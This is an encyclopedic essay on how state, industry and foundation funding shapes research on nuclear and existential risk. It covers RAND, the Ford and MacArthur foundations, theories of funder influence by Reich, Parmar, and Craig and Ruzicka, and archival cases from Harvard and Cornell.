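# Privately funded research on nuclear and existential risk: independence, agenda and influence on policy

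## How private, state and industry research on security risks differ

Privately funded research on nuclear and existential risk is paid for mainly by foundations or individual donors, rather than by governments or companies with a commercial stake in the subject. American foundations began to support studies of nuclear war in the 1950s. From about 2000, a second group of donors, many with fortunes from technology, began to fund research on a broader set of dangers, including engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The researchers work mostly in universities and think tanks and write largely for officials who could act on their findings.

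An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. Nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk. In a review of the field from about 2015, the charity evaluator GiveWell cites a 1979 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that an all-out war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians within thirty days. Smoke from burning cities might then cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Researchers disagree about whether these effects could cause human extinction.

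Private donors spend far less on nuclear security than the US government does. GiveWell estimated that philanthropists spent about $31 million a year on it between 2010 and 2012. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains American warheads, had a budget of $12.6 billion at around that time, including $1.9 billion for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But most of the NNSA's money pays for engineering and guards, and very little pays for the kind of policy analysis that foundations support.

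Much of that analysis comes from think tanks, organisations that produce policy analysis for officials, the press and the public. Their experts give interviews, testify to legislators and sometimes help to draft laws. Nick Cleveland-Stout, who chaired the Quincy Institute panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), had counted experts from seven foreign policy think tanks appearing before Congress in a single week. People with that kind of access need some independence for their advice to be worth having. Independence here means that researchers can choose questions, get data, reach conclusions, publish, and survive a funder's displeasure. An institute may have some of these freedoms and lack others. Its agenda is the set of questions it works on, and a funder can shape that agenda thoroughly without altering any report.

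### The state's researchers: RAND

RAND is the standard model of state-funded research. It began as an Army Air Forces project to retain the civilian scientists who had helped to win the Second World War. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the contract to December 1945 and the first report, on artificial satellites, to May 1946, while RAND's *Our History* dates its start to 1946. The project was part of the aircraft maker Douglas until 1948, when it became a separate nonprofit corporation. Private money helped it separate. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, the Ford Foundation made an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together gave RAND $1 million in operating capital.

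RAND's founders wanted its staff to choose their own subjects as far as possible, with wide access to Air Force information and protection from the service's doctrines. RAND's people like to tell the story of a study of bomber bases, which appears in its anniversary volume *Project AIR FORCE* (1996). In 1951 the Air Force asked where to put new overseas bases for its bombers. Its planners assumed, without quite admitting it, that American bombers would take off first, so they wanted the sites that best suited a first strike. The RAND team instead studied how to keep enough bombers intact after a Soviet surprise attack to strike back. They recommended hardening the bases, or moving bombers further from the Soviet Union and refuelling them in the air.

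The reasoning behind this is nuclear deterrence, the prevention of attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is weak if a first strike can destroy the forces needed to retaliate. Deterrence can also extend to allies. A nuclear umbrella state, such as Japan, has no nuclear weapons and relies on another country's. RAND's analysts later developed the idea of crisis stability, which means avoiding moves that might alarm an opponent enough that it considers using its weapons.

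Many Air Force officers disliked RAND's bomber recommendation, but it still reshaped American policy. So a sponsored institute can contradict its sponsor on something important. However, the disagreement was over how best to use the bombers, and nobody at RAND was asking whether the country should have them. Carl Builder, a long-serving analyst who wrote part of the anniversary volume, wrote that managers grew nervous about challenging clients and that RAND colleagues were often the first to attack people with radical ideas. Such nervousness can lead to self-censorship, in which researchers avoid a topic or soften a finding because a funder or employer might object, even though no one has told them to.

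Today the Air Force has a formal role in setting the agenda. RAND's *Work with Us* describes the yearly cycle for its Air Force division. In January an Air Force office gathers proposed topics from across the service and ranks them. In June a steering group under the vice chiefs of the Air Force and Space Force approves the plan, and projects start on 1 October. Generals and senior civilians can propose extra studies at any time, up to an annual ceiling. Across the whole organisation, RAND describes its topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", which differs from what the founders intended. Even so, the U.S. Air Force's 2019 budget papers described the Air Force programme as mainly about mid- to long-term problems, with quick help for senior officers as well.

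In exchange, RAND gets access. It runs four federally funded research and development centres, for the Air Force, the Army, the Department of Homeland Security and a group of defence offices listed in RAND's *About NSRD*. The American procurement rule *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* lets such centres see government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, beyond what an ordinary contractor sees. It also requires them to be objective and free from conflicts of interest, and to disclose their affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. Most RAND research is open and free, but the Air Force division puts only final reports that have passed clearance on the public website, according to RAND's *Force Modernization and Employment Program*. Other drafts go to a RAND portal that only Air Force personnel can enter.

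State funding can be withdrawn, although the procurement rule encourages long relationships and state money looked the safest kind for decades. *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the closure of the Pentagon's in-house group for long-range strategy and cancelled its contracts. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of about $20 million. Andrew Krepinevich, a defence analyst who defended the office, credited it with often contrarian work in which it predicted China's military challenge decades ahead.

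The Pentagon also shut the Minerva Research Initiative, its programme for university social science. Nicholas Evans (2025), one of the researchers affected, was on a team that lost three defence projects, including one on AI policy. The president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded think tank, told staff in a letter that the Pentagon had ended all the institute's tasks for the weapons-testing office (CBS News, *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*). Congress had created that office in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons performed.

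### Research inside a company

Industry research is work that a company with a commercial stake carries out or sponsors. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wanted to know whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and to stop them from doing so if they could. Anthropic acknowledged that secrecy makes this hard for a private firm to assess alone. NNSA staff therefore spent a year red teaming the models (probing them for dangerous answers) in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that let the company's staff work with it. They used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)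 reports that the company announced 96% accuracy in testing.

Few outsiders could have done this work, because it required the company's model and the government's secrets, and a university group would have had neither. But the company's own product had raised the problem, and the company was still free to decide how far to pursue it and how much to disclose.

A company's freedom to choose its research also lets it end that research or withhold the results. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had studied how prepared the company and the world were for AI at or above human level, and moved its members to other teams. Four anonymous sources later told the magazine *Wired* that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused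 of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* repeats the allegation, while beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* includes the company's reply that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope. The dispute was about research on jobs and growth, so it is only indirect evidence about security research, although a company has the same power to withhold findings in both fields.

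### Research on foundation money

Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, now the Belfer Center, is an example of the private model. It grew out of a 1973 grant from the Ford Foundation, which wanted to train new experts in arms control, the negotiated limitation of weapons, and to bring new ideas into the field. Matthew Evangelista (2025) traces this history in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, using archives and his own experience. The centre funded eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year and had 21 research fellows in its second. More than 400 passed through over the next quarter of a century. Training people was as much a part of the centre's work as producing reports, and this broad purpose gave its scholars considerable freedom.

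Such a centre has no right to secret data, which limits its work on some subjects much more than on others. In 1972, a year before Ford's grant to their programme, physicists and political scientists at Cornell University who opposed the American air war in Indochina published a study of it that drew on open sources. Evangelista reports that US military academies nevertheless kept the book on course reading lists into this century. A study of current war plans would depend far more on secret data.

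Foundations also lose interest. After the Cold War, the Ford Foundation turned to social justice and education at home. The Harvard centre was lucky to have an endowment, which provided a continuing income, and the Belfer family re-endowed it in 1997.

Ford was one of a few large funders. The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago began funding work on peace and security in 1984, spent some $460 million on nuclear security over three decades, and later left the field. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gave about $10 million a year in 2014, roughly as much as MacArthur. The Ploughshares Fund gave about $8 million and put more of its effort into advocacy, including for cuts to the American nuclear weapons budget. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is newer and a major funder of work on existential risk. Newcomers often confuse the Carnegie Corporation, which makes grants, with the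 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that has received Corporation money.

Besides research and teaching, these funders pay for Track 2 dialogue, or unofficial talks between experts from rival states. Talks that also include officials are usually called Track 1.5. A physicist or a retired general can use these talks to try out an idea without committing a government to it. Ford supported a series of such meetings between Soviet and American scientists. GiveWell's understanding was that the US government gave at most limited support to such dialogue, or to advocacy, advanced education and policy development.

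### The three compared

The table describes typical cases, and each column has exceptions.

| | State | Industry | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The sponsoring agency, with advice from the institute | Managers, usually with the company's products in view | The funder picks the field; researchers choose within it, with less room under a project grant |
| Secret or proprietary data | Wide access, under security rules | The company's own data; state secrets only if a government shares them | No special right; mostly open sources |
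| Right to publish | After clearance; some reports go to the sponsor alone | At the company's discretion | Usually free, subject to the terms of the grant |
| Time horizon | Mid- to long-term, plus urgent requests | Tied to products and business plans | A few years for a grant, decades with an endowment |
| Ease of withdrawal | Often stable for years, but a minister can cancel quickly | At will | Easy when a grant ends, hard with an endowment |
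| To whom the work answers | The agency and, through it, the legislature | Executives and owners | Trustees or a donor, and academic peers |

Few organisations draw on only one type of funder. Federal agencies supplied 92% of RAND's American contract and grant revenue in the year to September 2025, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, but RAND also takes gifts, which it uses for questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has a more mixed group of funders. The top tier of its published supporter list for October 2024 to September 2025 consists of Amazon, Coefficient Giving, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and a Pentagon office, with Japan's embassy one tier down.

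Some of this money is stakeholder funding, which comes from a body with an interest in the policy under study, such as a weapons maker or a government that relies on nuclear weapons. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control over its work. That promise covers what its analysts write, but not perspective filtering, which is the influence funders have by choosing which people, questions and institutions get money. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear policy at Sciences Po in Paris, described at the Quincy panel how a think tank that knows what its funders expect hires analysts who already agree with them. The funding therefore has an effect even though the analysts are sincere.

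The form of funding matters as well as its source. A project grant pays for a defined piece of work with agreed outputs, while an organisation may spend general operating support, or core funding, as it sees fit. Analysts who notice a new danger can start studying it soon if they have core funding. If they rely on project grants, they must first finish the work they promised and then persuade somebody to pay for the new study. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, a consultancy, told the Quincy Institute panel that the form of funding affects autonomy more than who provides it. She drew on a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries, in which a fifth of the think tanks got 80% or more of their money from one donor. The think tanks described themselves, by email, so the survey cannot really establish which matters more. Terán Valdez also said that core funding may make an organisation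 slower to adapt.

Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and an institute can increase it by refusing some funding. Pelopidas's own research programme, Nuclear Knowledges, refuses money from makers of nuclear weapons and from the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states, including France. It also refuses money from disarmament advocates, on the ground that donors with a cause have an interest in the findings too. By that standard, Ploughshares would presumably count as an interested donor.

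## Arguments for and against leaving such research to private donors

No country leaves research on nuclear war to private donors alone. The practical questions are whether donors pay for work that states and companies do not, and how far to trust the results. Much of the disagreement is about independence, which is easier to assess by separating its five parts and asking how an outsider could test each one.

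### Five tests of independence

An outsider can test the choice of question by comparing what researchers wanted to study with what they got money for. The best evidence is rejected applications and letters that show who first suggested a project. Access to data is simpler to test, by checking whether the researchers saw the documents and measurements their question required. The test for conclusions is whether any findings went against the funder's known preferences. RAND's 1951 study of bomber bases passes this test, since many Air Force officers disliked its recommendation. The test for publication is whether unwelcome findings came out in full and on time. Whether researchers can survive offending a funder takes longest to judge, because it depends on what happened to their grants and jobs in the years afterward.

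Passing one test is little evidence of passing the others, and some passes mean little in themselves. Funders and researchers who agree from the start will pass the tests on conclusions, publication and survival without trying, so a clean record on all three doesn't show that an institute is independent if it has never offended its funder. The dispute is therefore mostly about the choice of question, which is also the hardest to observe because a study that nobody paid for leaves no report.

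### The case for private money

A defence ministry has little reason to fund research on whether it needs its weapons. Companies have little reason to fund such research either, because a lower chance of nuclear war is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so no firm can sell it to them individually.

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, based a general defence of foundations on gaps of this kind. He makes two arguments in a Boston Review essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). The pluralism argument is that foundations weaken "government orthodoxy" because officials no longer decide alone which public goods there should be. The discovery argument is that foundations can work on a longer horizon than businesses or elected officials, and can take risks on policy experiments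 that neither would routinely take. Reich later saw discovery as the main role of foundations. In his book, as summarised in Stanford PACS's *Just Giving*, he argues that the public's many small gifts should spread power over public goods, and that foundations should aim for long-term innovations that democracies can learn from.

The discovery argument applies well to nuclear war because the danger in any one year may be small. If the chance of war were, for illustration, 0.5% a year, it would be about 2% over a four-year presidential term and about 22% over fifty years. An official who ignored the risk would probably see no war during that term, but an organisation that expects to exist for fifty years has reason to care about the larger number. Eric Beerbohm, a political philosopher who replied to Reich in Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, noted that 90% of American foundations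 have no end date. Legislators, by contrast, rely on stopgap bills, and administrations try to boost the economy in time for elections.

Reich's argument was about social policy, however, and it fits nuclear risk imperfectly. A foundation can pay for a trial of a new school programme, measure the results and hand the programme to the government if it works, but nobody can run a trial of nuclear deterrence. Donors can try out smaller things, such as a channel for talks with a rival's scientists or a method for checking that states are keeping a treaty. Even then, if no war follows, it is very hard to tell whether the work helped.

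This lack of feedback makes open publication more valuable. Experts who dislike a published study's conclusions can check it, while an official who relies on a classified study has to trust the few people with clearance. Military academies, for example, could read Cornell's study of the Indochina air war and judge it for themselves.

Beerbohm accepts a modest version of the discovery argument but thinks it may justify a foundation that outlives an election cycle without justifying a permanent one. If it does justify a permanent foundation, that foundation may take over work that citizens have a duty to do through their government. Legislators who see a foundation paying for talks with Russian scientists may feel no need to fund them, and the talks then end when the foundation withdraws. Ford and MacArthur both left the nuclear field, so this is a real possibility.

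The donors also need not be rich. Thousands of people could pool small sums for the same long-term work, and no one person would have as much influence as a rich donor. But they would have to stay interested in a remote danger for decades, and voters already seem to find that difficult.

Reich's argument is about what foundations can do, and a foundation that can wait fifty years can also leave after five. In *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, his Boston Review reply to critics, Reich said he was offering a standard for judging foundations, not a verdict on them. He found that almost all the critics who discussed how foundations actually perform were sceptical.

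### Accountability and its price

Reich is also a critic of foundations. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* quotes him as writing, "Foundations are plutocratic. We should not pretend otherwise." Rich people decide what the money is for, voters cannot remove them, and a permanent foundation continues to follow their wishes after they die. The public also pays part of the cost. At a tax rate of 35%, a deductible gift of $1 million costs the donor $650,000 and the treasury $350,000 in lost revenue.

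A bad idea about deterrence could harm people in other countries who have no say over the American foundation that funded it, whereas a bad idea about schools harms the pupils it is tried on. Those people cannot vote in American elections either, so a Pentagon-funded institute is no more accountable to them.

Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grant-maker, replied in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* that foundations are more accountable than they look. They worry about their reputations, the tax authorities oversee them, and legislators can change the law if they dislike what a foundation does. He compared foundations with Supreme Court justices, who never face voters but still take notice of public opinion. Kramer saw wealth as the underlying problem. Billionaires who spend their own money on policy need not disclose it, and they are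 exempt from the limits on direct lobbying that apply to foundations.

This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for private money. Kramer mentions that critics often accuse foundations of being too cautious about politically sensitive subjects. If fear of legislators restrains foundations, they will be slow to fund research that contradicts those legislators. The more a defender stresses that foundations fear official displeasure, the less they can claim that foundations are free to provoke it. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, another reply to Reich, puts more weight on foundations' freedom. It argues that because foundations escape oversight, they can explore paths that more accountable institutions do not take, and that the public should be wary of them for the same reason.

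Another argument for allowing private donors to fund research is that a report has no legal force and elected officials can ignore it. This protects the public better against a bad study than against a well-funded campaign to get the study adopted. Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, argued in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates* that foundations add to pluralism when they support advocacy, since advocacy is a major way for citizens to use their rights of speech and assembly. American law forbids foundations to lobby legislators, with narrow exceptions, but Brest pointed out that the nonprofit organisations they fund face looser rules. A donor's money can therefore still support groups that try to influence votes in Congress.

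### Parmar on the outlook of trustees

Unlike Reich, who worries that donors can act as they please, Inderjeet Parmar, a political scientist at City, University of London, worries that they usually stay close to the government. *The "Big 3" Foundations and American Global Power* (Parmar 2015) describes the boards of the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations as a single social world, whose members went to the same elite universities and then worked for leading law firms, large corporations or the State Department. *Foundation Networks and American Hegemony*, also by Parmar, lists four "fictions" about these foundations: that they are separate from the state, party politics, business and ideology.

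Parmar draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's theory of hegemony, in which power rests largely on consent because people come to see arrangements that favour an elite as natural. Parmar argues that foundations help produce this consent by paying for scholars, conferences and institutes. They decline to fund research that fundamentally questions the social order, and scholars learn which topics to avoid. Foundations don't need to dictate conclusions, and scholars would reject the money if they tried. Parmar quotes the political theorist Harold Laski, who wrote in 1930 that "dangerous" problems are "not likely to be investigated, especially not by 'dangerous' men". He adds that many projects that look like a university's idea began at the foundation.

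Privately funded researchers could always be free to reach and publish their own conclusions, yet still lack independence in choosing which questions to study. This perspective filtering would happen because the trustees share a background and favor questions that reflect it.

Will Inboden reviewed Parmar's 2012 book, *Foundations of the American Century*, for Philanthropy Roundtable under the title "Conspiracy Philanthropy". Parmar answered that a conspiracy implies a meeting, and that people with the same schooling and business interests will reach a common view without one. The book's reviewer in *Times Higher Education* agreed that the foundations had built networks of thinkers, but objected that Parmar had not shown that they meant to extend American power. They may have believed that their values would do people good. This matters for judging the trustees' motives, but it makes little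 difference to the agenda, because trustees who share the same beliefs will turn down the same applications even if they are sincere.

In *The Power Elite*, the historian Nicole Sackley (2014) makes a more damaging criticism of Parmar's account. She accepts that mid-century trustees came from the same small world as the officials who made foreign policy, and says that historians already knew this. But she objects that Parmar drew his portrait of the boards mainly from the 1930s and 1940s, then concluded that little had changed in the seventy years since. He also neglected arguments within foundations and the staff who screened and managed the grants. In Chile, the Ford Foundation had spent over a decade building a network of centre-left economists, who became targets of repression after the 1973 coup brought free-market economists to power. Over the next two decades, many American business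 leaders and neoconservatives came to regard the big foundations as out of step. If elites disagree that much, one foundation may fund research that another refuses.

Parmar says that conservative foundations differ from liberal ones in style but not in substance, like a good cop and a bad cop. This seems too easy, because if both agreement and disagreement among foundations support the theory, it is hard to see what could count against it.

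In 2019, the foundations of Charles Koch, a libertarian industrialist, and George Soros, a liberal financier, each gave $500,000 to help launch the Quincy Institute, which opposes American military intervention and later hosted the panel on think tank funding. Parmar and Yin (2021), in *American foundations, think tanks and the liberal international order*, count more than $13 million in Koch grants to five universities from 2015, as part of an effort to train people in a less interventionist strategy. They concede that Koch did not buy anyone's opinions, since the leading scholars had argued for restraint for years, and that the money may broaden the debate. But they interpret the institute as an attempt to strengthen America's position in the world rather than give it up.

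Private donors can fund dissent from a policy that both main American parties have supported. Parmar's remaining claim is that they will not fund dissent from American leadership itself. This is narrower than his original claim, but it can be tested.

### Craig and Ruzicka on the nonproliferation complex

Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, of Aberystwyth University, have a similar suspicion about nuclear policy. In *Who's in, who's out?* (2012), they coined the term "nonproliferation complex" for the loose group of academic programmes, think tanks, campaign groups, foundations and government departments whose formal purpose is to reduce nuclear danger. Nonproliferation means stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to more states.

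Craig and Ruzicka's argument starts with the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and states that had them agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The governments that would have to disarm also pay for much of what Craig and Ruzicka call the nonproliferation complex, the organisations that work to reduce nuclear danger. Organisations that pushed these governments hard to disarm would have risked their funding and access, so most settled for keeping the bomb from countries hostile to the West. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, although the nuclear powers had not disarmed. Craig and Ruzicka think much of the complex backed the extension because without the treaty it would have lost its purpose and funding.

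Craig and Ruzicka argue that the nonproliferation complex has done great harm. In their account, years of warnings about Iraq's nuclear ambitions gave the Bush administration a ready justification for the 2003 invasion, and people who had issued the warnings found it awkward to object. They add that the invasion might well have happened anyway. They also think the complex stifled debate about alternatives, such as a world government with control of all nuclear weapons, or the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's proposal to accept the spread of these weapons because they make their owners cautious.

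The theory covers both government and foundation money, so if it is right, private donors have failed to do what the pluralism argument requires of them. Some history supports the theory. Evangelista calls arms control "a conservative alternative to nuclear disarmament", because the Soviet-American agreements of the 1970s left each side free to keep accumulating tens of thousands of weapons.

But donors may prefer gradual measures because they think these work. Craig and Ruzicka themselves believe that a world of sovereign states cannot disarm by conventional means, because nuclear weapons are easy to hide and a few of them could be decisive. A donor who agrees and thinks world government is unachievable has an honest reason to fund smaller steps.

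The Ploughshares Fund took some of those steps. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Joseph Cirincione* (2023), the fund's former president stresses how much coordinated funding among disarmament groups mattered for two achievements, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. New START fits Craig and Ruzicka's account, since it left both countries with large arsenals. The Iran agreement fits less well, because its supporters saw it as an alternative to war, so part of the complex was working against the kind of war that, in their account, its warnings make easier.

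Waltz also had little trouble getting published. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, published his case for the spread of nuclear weapons in 1981. In 2012 *Foreign Affairs* ran his article on why Iran should get the bomb. The magazine's publisher, the Council on Foreign Relations, had received about $700,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation between 1928 and 1945, according to Parmar and Yin. If Waltz's idea lacked anything, it was probably a research programme with staff and fellowships, and only evidence about grants can show why it lacked one.

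Some critics of official policy received grants. Under Ruth Adams, the first director of its peace programme, the MacArthur Foundation gave $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years. One was Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War. Evangelista also mentions physicists who combined MacArthur-supported research with antinuclear activism. But almost any theory of foundation funding would allow for some dissenters among 655 recipients, so the share of the money that reached them matters more.

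### What each argument predicts

If the discovery argument is right, private donors should fund research that no one else is ready to pay for, such as studies of how nuclear war would affect the climate or how to verify a treaty not yet negotiated. They should start before officials are interested and continue after public attention fades. They should leave research on missile accuracy to the state, which has the data and a reason to pay for it.

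According to the pluralism argument, each foundation can have narrow interests as long as those interests differ. Together, the foundations should then cover questions that no defence ministry would choose, including whether a country should have nuclear weapons at all and whether a country under the American nuclear umbrella, such as Japan, would be safer outside it.

If donors' lack of accountability matters most, research topics are likely to gain funding when a new donor becomes rich and lose it when a foundation changes presidents, whether or not the danger has changed. Research that might embarrass a donor's business is also likely to be scarce, as critics of technology donors in the existential risk field already allege. If Kramer is right about informal accountability, research that might anger legislators is likely to be scarce too.

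Parmar's theory implies that donors will fund plenty of research on how the United States should lead and very little on whether it should, and that Koch's grantees will be no different from Ford's in this respect. Craig and Ruzicka's theory implies that donors will fund plenty of research on Iran, North Korea and loose nuclear material, but little on deadlines for American disarmament.

Some evidence fits more than one of these predictions. A shortage of research on abolishing American nuclear weapons would fit both Parmar's account and Craig and Ruzicka's, but it would also appear if few scholars wanted to do such research or if most thought it hopeless. Counting reports cannot distinguish between these explanations, but rejected applications and interviews can help. Egeland and Pelopidas used interviews in *No such thing as a free donation?* to study stakeholder funding at think tanks.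 Each of the observations below would make some explanations more likely than others, although no single grant would be conclusive.

| Argument | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Donors widen the agenda (pluralism) | Foundations fund studies that contradict officials, then renew the grants | Foundations' topics closely match those of government agencies |
| Donors are patient (discovery) | Grants begin before public alarm and continue after it | Grants rise and fall with the headlines |
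| Donors answer to nobody | Topics change with a donor's wealth or leadership while the danger stays the same | Donors change course after outside criticism or new evidence |
| Trustees share the governing elite's outlook (Parmar) | Liberal and conservative foundations both reject good proposals that question American leadership | Large, lasting grants go to people who want the United States to give up its leading position |
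| Money favours the existing nuclear order (Craig and Ruzicka) | Organisations lose funding after they press the nuclear powers to disarm | Such organisations keep their funding, or lose it for unrelated reasons |

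## What archives show about foundations and university research

Evangelista's history of arms control research draws on papers from Cornell, Harvard and the Ford, MacArthur and Koch foundations. He works in Cornell's government department and took part in some of the events he describes. One of the foundations he discusses paid for a book of his, and he once wrote to his university to complain about money it owed. He calls the account "idiosyncratic" and leaves out Princeton's programme. He checked his memory with colleagues, several of whom appear in the account. The journal accepted the article three days after receiving it, so reviewers had little time to check it. The letters he quotes are strong evidence, but his reports of conversations are weaker.

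### How Ford chose its universities

McGeorge Bundy became president of the Ford Foundation in 1966. He had been a dean at Harvard and then President Kennedy's national security adviser, and had helped to expand the war in Vietnam. Bundy and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, worried that the arms control experts of the Second World War generation would retire with nobody to replace them. According to a story told at Harvard, the two men sketched a plan for university centres on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen. Steven Miller, a long-serving member of the Harvard centre who pieced together its history, told Evangelista that the story might be true.

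In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control, acting on a report from consultants chosen by the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy. Harvard got $3 million and Cornell got $400,000 over five years, which left about $1.1 million for everyone else. Ford offered the grants on its own initiative, and Bundy avoided the foundation's usual procedures. Evangelista thinks Harvard got its money so informally mainly because Bundy was in charge.

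Bundy's presidency explains the speed of the grant better than it explains the choice of Harvard, because Ford had already funded both the university and Doty. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's International Affairs Center* records a Ford gift of $12.5 million for international programmes in 1964, two years before Bundy arrived, and calls it the largest single gift in the university's history. Ford began funding Doty's Soviet-American study group in 1963, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*.

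The independence at issue here is the freedom to choose research questions. A foundation that picks its grantees through friends receives few applications to reject, so historians can't compare the projects it funded with those it turned down. But one case shows the effect of knowing the right people. While Bundy was in government, he opposed informal contacts between American and Soviet scientists when Leo Szilard, a maverick physicist, proposed them. At Ford, he supported better-connected scientists who were doing much the same thing. *American Power and Philanthropic Warfare* describes relations between foundations and the American state as "highly cooperative and interpenetrated", and Bundy's career fits that description well.

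Ford also funded scholars who disagreed with Bundy. Cornell's Peace Studies Program, the only one of the centres with "peace" in its name, had already published its study of the bombing of Indochina, part of a war that Bundy had helped to expand. Its founder, the chemist Franklin Long, had been assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. President Nixon later refused to appoint him head of the National Science Foundation because Long opposed missile defences.

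Grantees also felt able to criticise arms control in their reports to Ford. In Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, which covers the year to February 1977, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote about SALT, the American-Soviet talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. He thought the limits had at best sped up improvements in weapons technology and at worst set a minimum size for the arsenals as well as a maximum. He also noted an argument that agreements between superpowers succeed at the expense of smaller countries. This is some evidence that grantees could reach their own conclusions, but not much, because Lederberg still wanted arms control to work and recommended more study of weapons in space.

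Arms control was a small programme by Ford's standards. According to the history of the foundation in the archive catalogue Empire ADC, about 80% of the international division's budget in the 1970s went to grantees in developing countries, and arms control shared the rest with several other subjects. Yet by 1979 Ford was the biggest funder of arms control in the United States and abroad. When one foundation can lead a field with a fraction of its budget, the field suffers if that foundation's president develops other interests.

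### Endowments and Cornell's unkept promise

Ford foresaw the problem and tried to solve it with endowments. In May 1977 it gave Harvard $4 million for a permanent centre, The Harvard Crimson reported in *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. (Evangelista dates the gift to the same time as Cornell's endowment, which came in 1978.) Kendall's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* quotes an associate dean, Ira Jackson, who told a student reporter that the endowment was attractive because the centre would not have to take on "job shop" studies for the government or rely on "soft" annual grants. Harvard did not match Ford's money but gave the centre permanent offices.

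Cornell's endowment was smaller and came with more conditions. In 1978 Ford offered $500,000 if Cornell added $250,000. The fund was to support the Peace Studies Program for ten years and then continue permanently. Ford's letter of December 1978 also required Cornell to pay $30,000 a year of its own money towards the programme, on top of the income from the fund, and to increase that sum as the university's budget grew. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted the terms and told Bundy he would also look for additional endowment.

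Cornell never paid the supplement. Judith Reppy, a member of the programme, found the commitment in the files, and in 1983 a university vice president, Robert Barker, wrote in a memo that Cornell might be "delinquent". He quoted Rhodes's promise and added, "We have not done this." Later appeals also failed, including a letter Evangelista sent to a vice provost in 2016. Evangelista is not a neutral witness, but the case doesn't depend on his memory, because Ford's letter sets out the obligation and Barker admitted that Cornell had not met part of it. The university did provide some office space and administrative help, but both shrank over time.

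The missing $30,000 a year was a large sum for a small programme. If the $750,000 fund paid out an illustrative 5% a year, it would yield $37,500, and the missing payment would have made up over two-fifths of the programme's secure income. Had it kept pace with inflation, the annual payment would have reached nearly $150,000 by 2025.

This episode is about whether researchers can keep working when outside interest fades. Ford was not displeased with Cornell, and nobody at Cornell seems to have objected to the programme's findings. But the Ford staff who remembered the agreement moved on, and the foundation did not enforce it, although it could have demanded its endowment back. An endowment protects researchers if the donor changes its mind, but the university holds the money and decides on everything else the researchers need.

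A more specific promise worked better. In 2002 the MacArthur Foundation offered to fund university posts for scientists to work on security policy, provided that the universities kept funding the posts afterwards. Many universities used the money for existing posts, but Cornell, with its provost's support, created a new one, whose second holder was still there in 2025. Universities are probably less likely to neglect a commitment to a professor's post than one to make an annual payment described in a letter.

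Outside money can also help researchers leave a university that opposes their work. In 1951 Yale's president objected to the "policy-relevant" work of its centre for international studies. The Rockefeller Foundation helped the centre move to Princeton, and many of the professors went with it.

### MacArthur's early programme and the lean years

By the early 1980s few young people worked in the field, as many had avoided security studies after Vietnam. Jerome Wiesner, a member of MacArthur's board, hoped that graduate students and recent PhDs would ask "rude questions" of established scholars. Kennette Benedict, who later directed the programme, recalls this in a conversation with two colleagues, *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater). MacArthur paid for fellowships at the leading universities and, through the Social Science Research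 Council, for scholars elsewhere. Journalists, activists and independent analysts could apply for separate grants.

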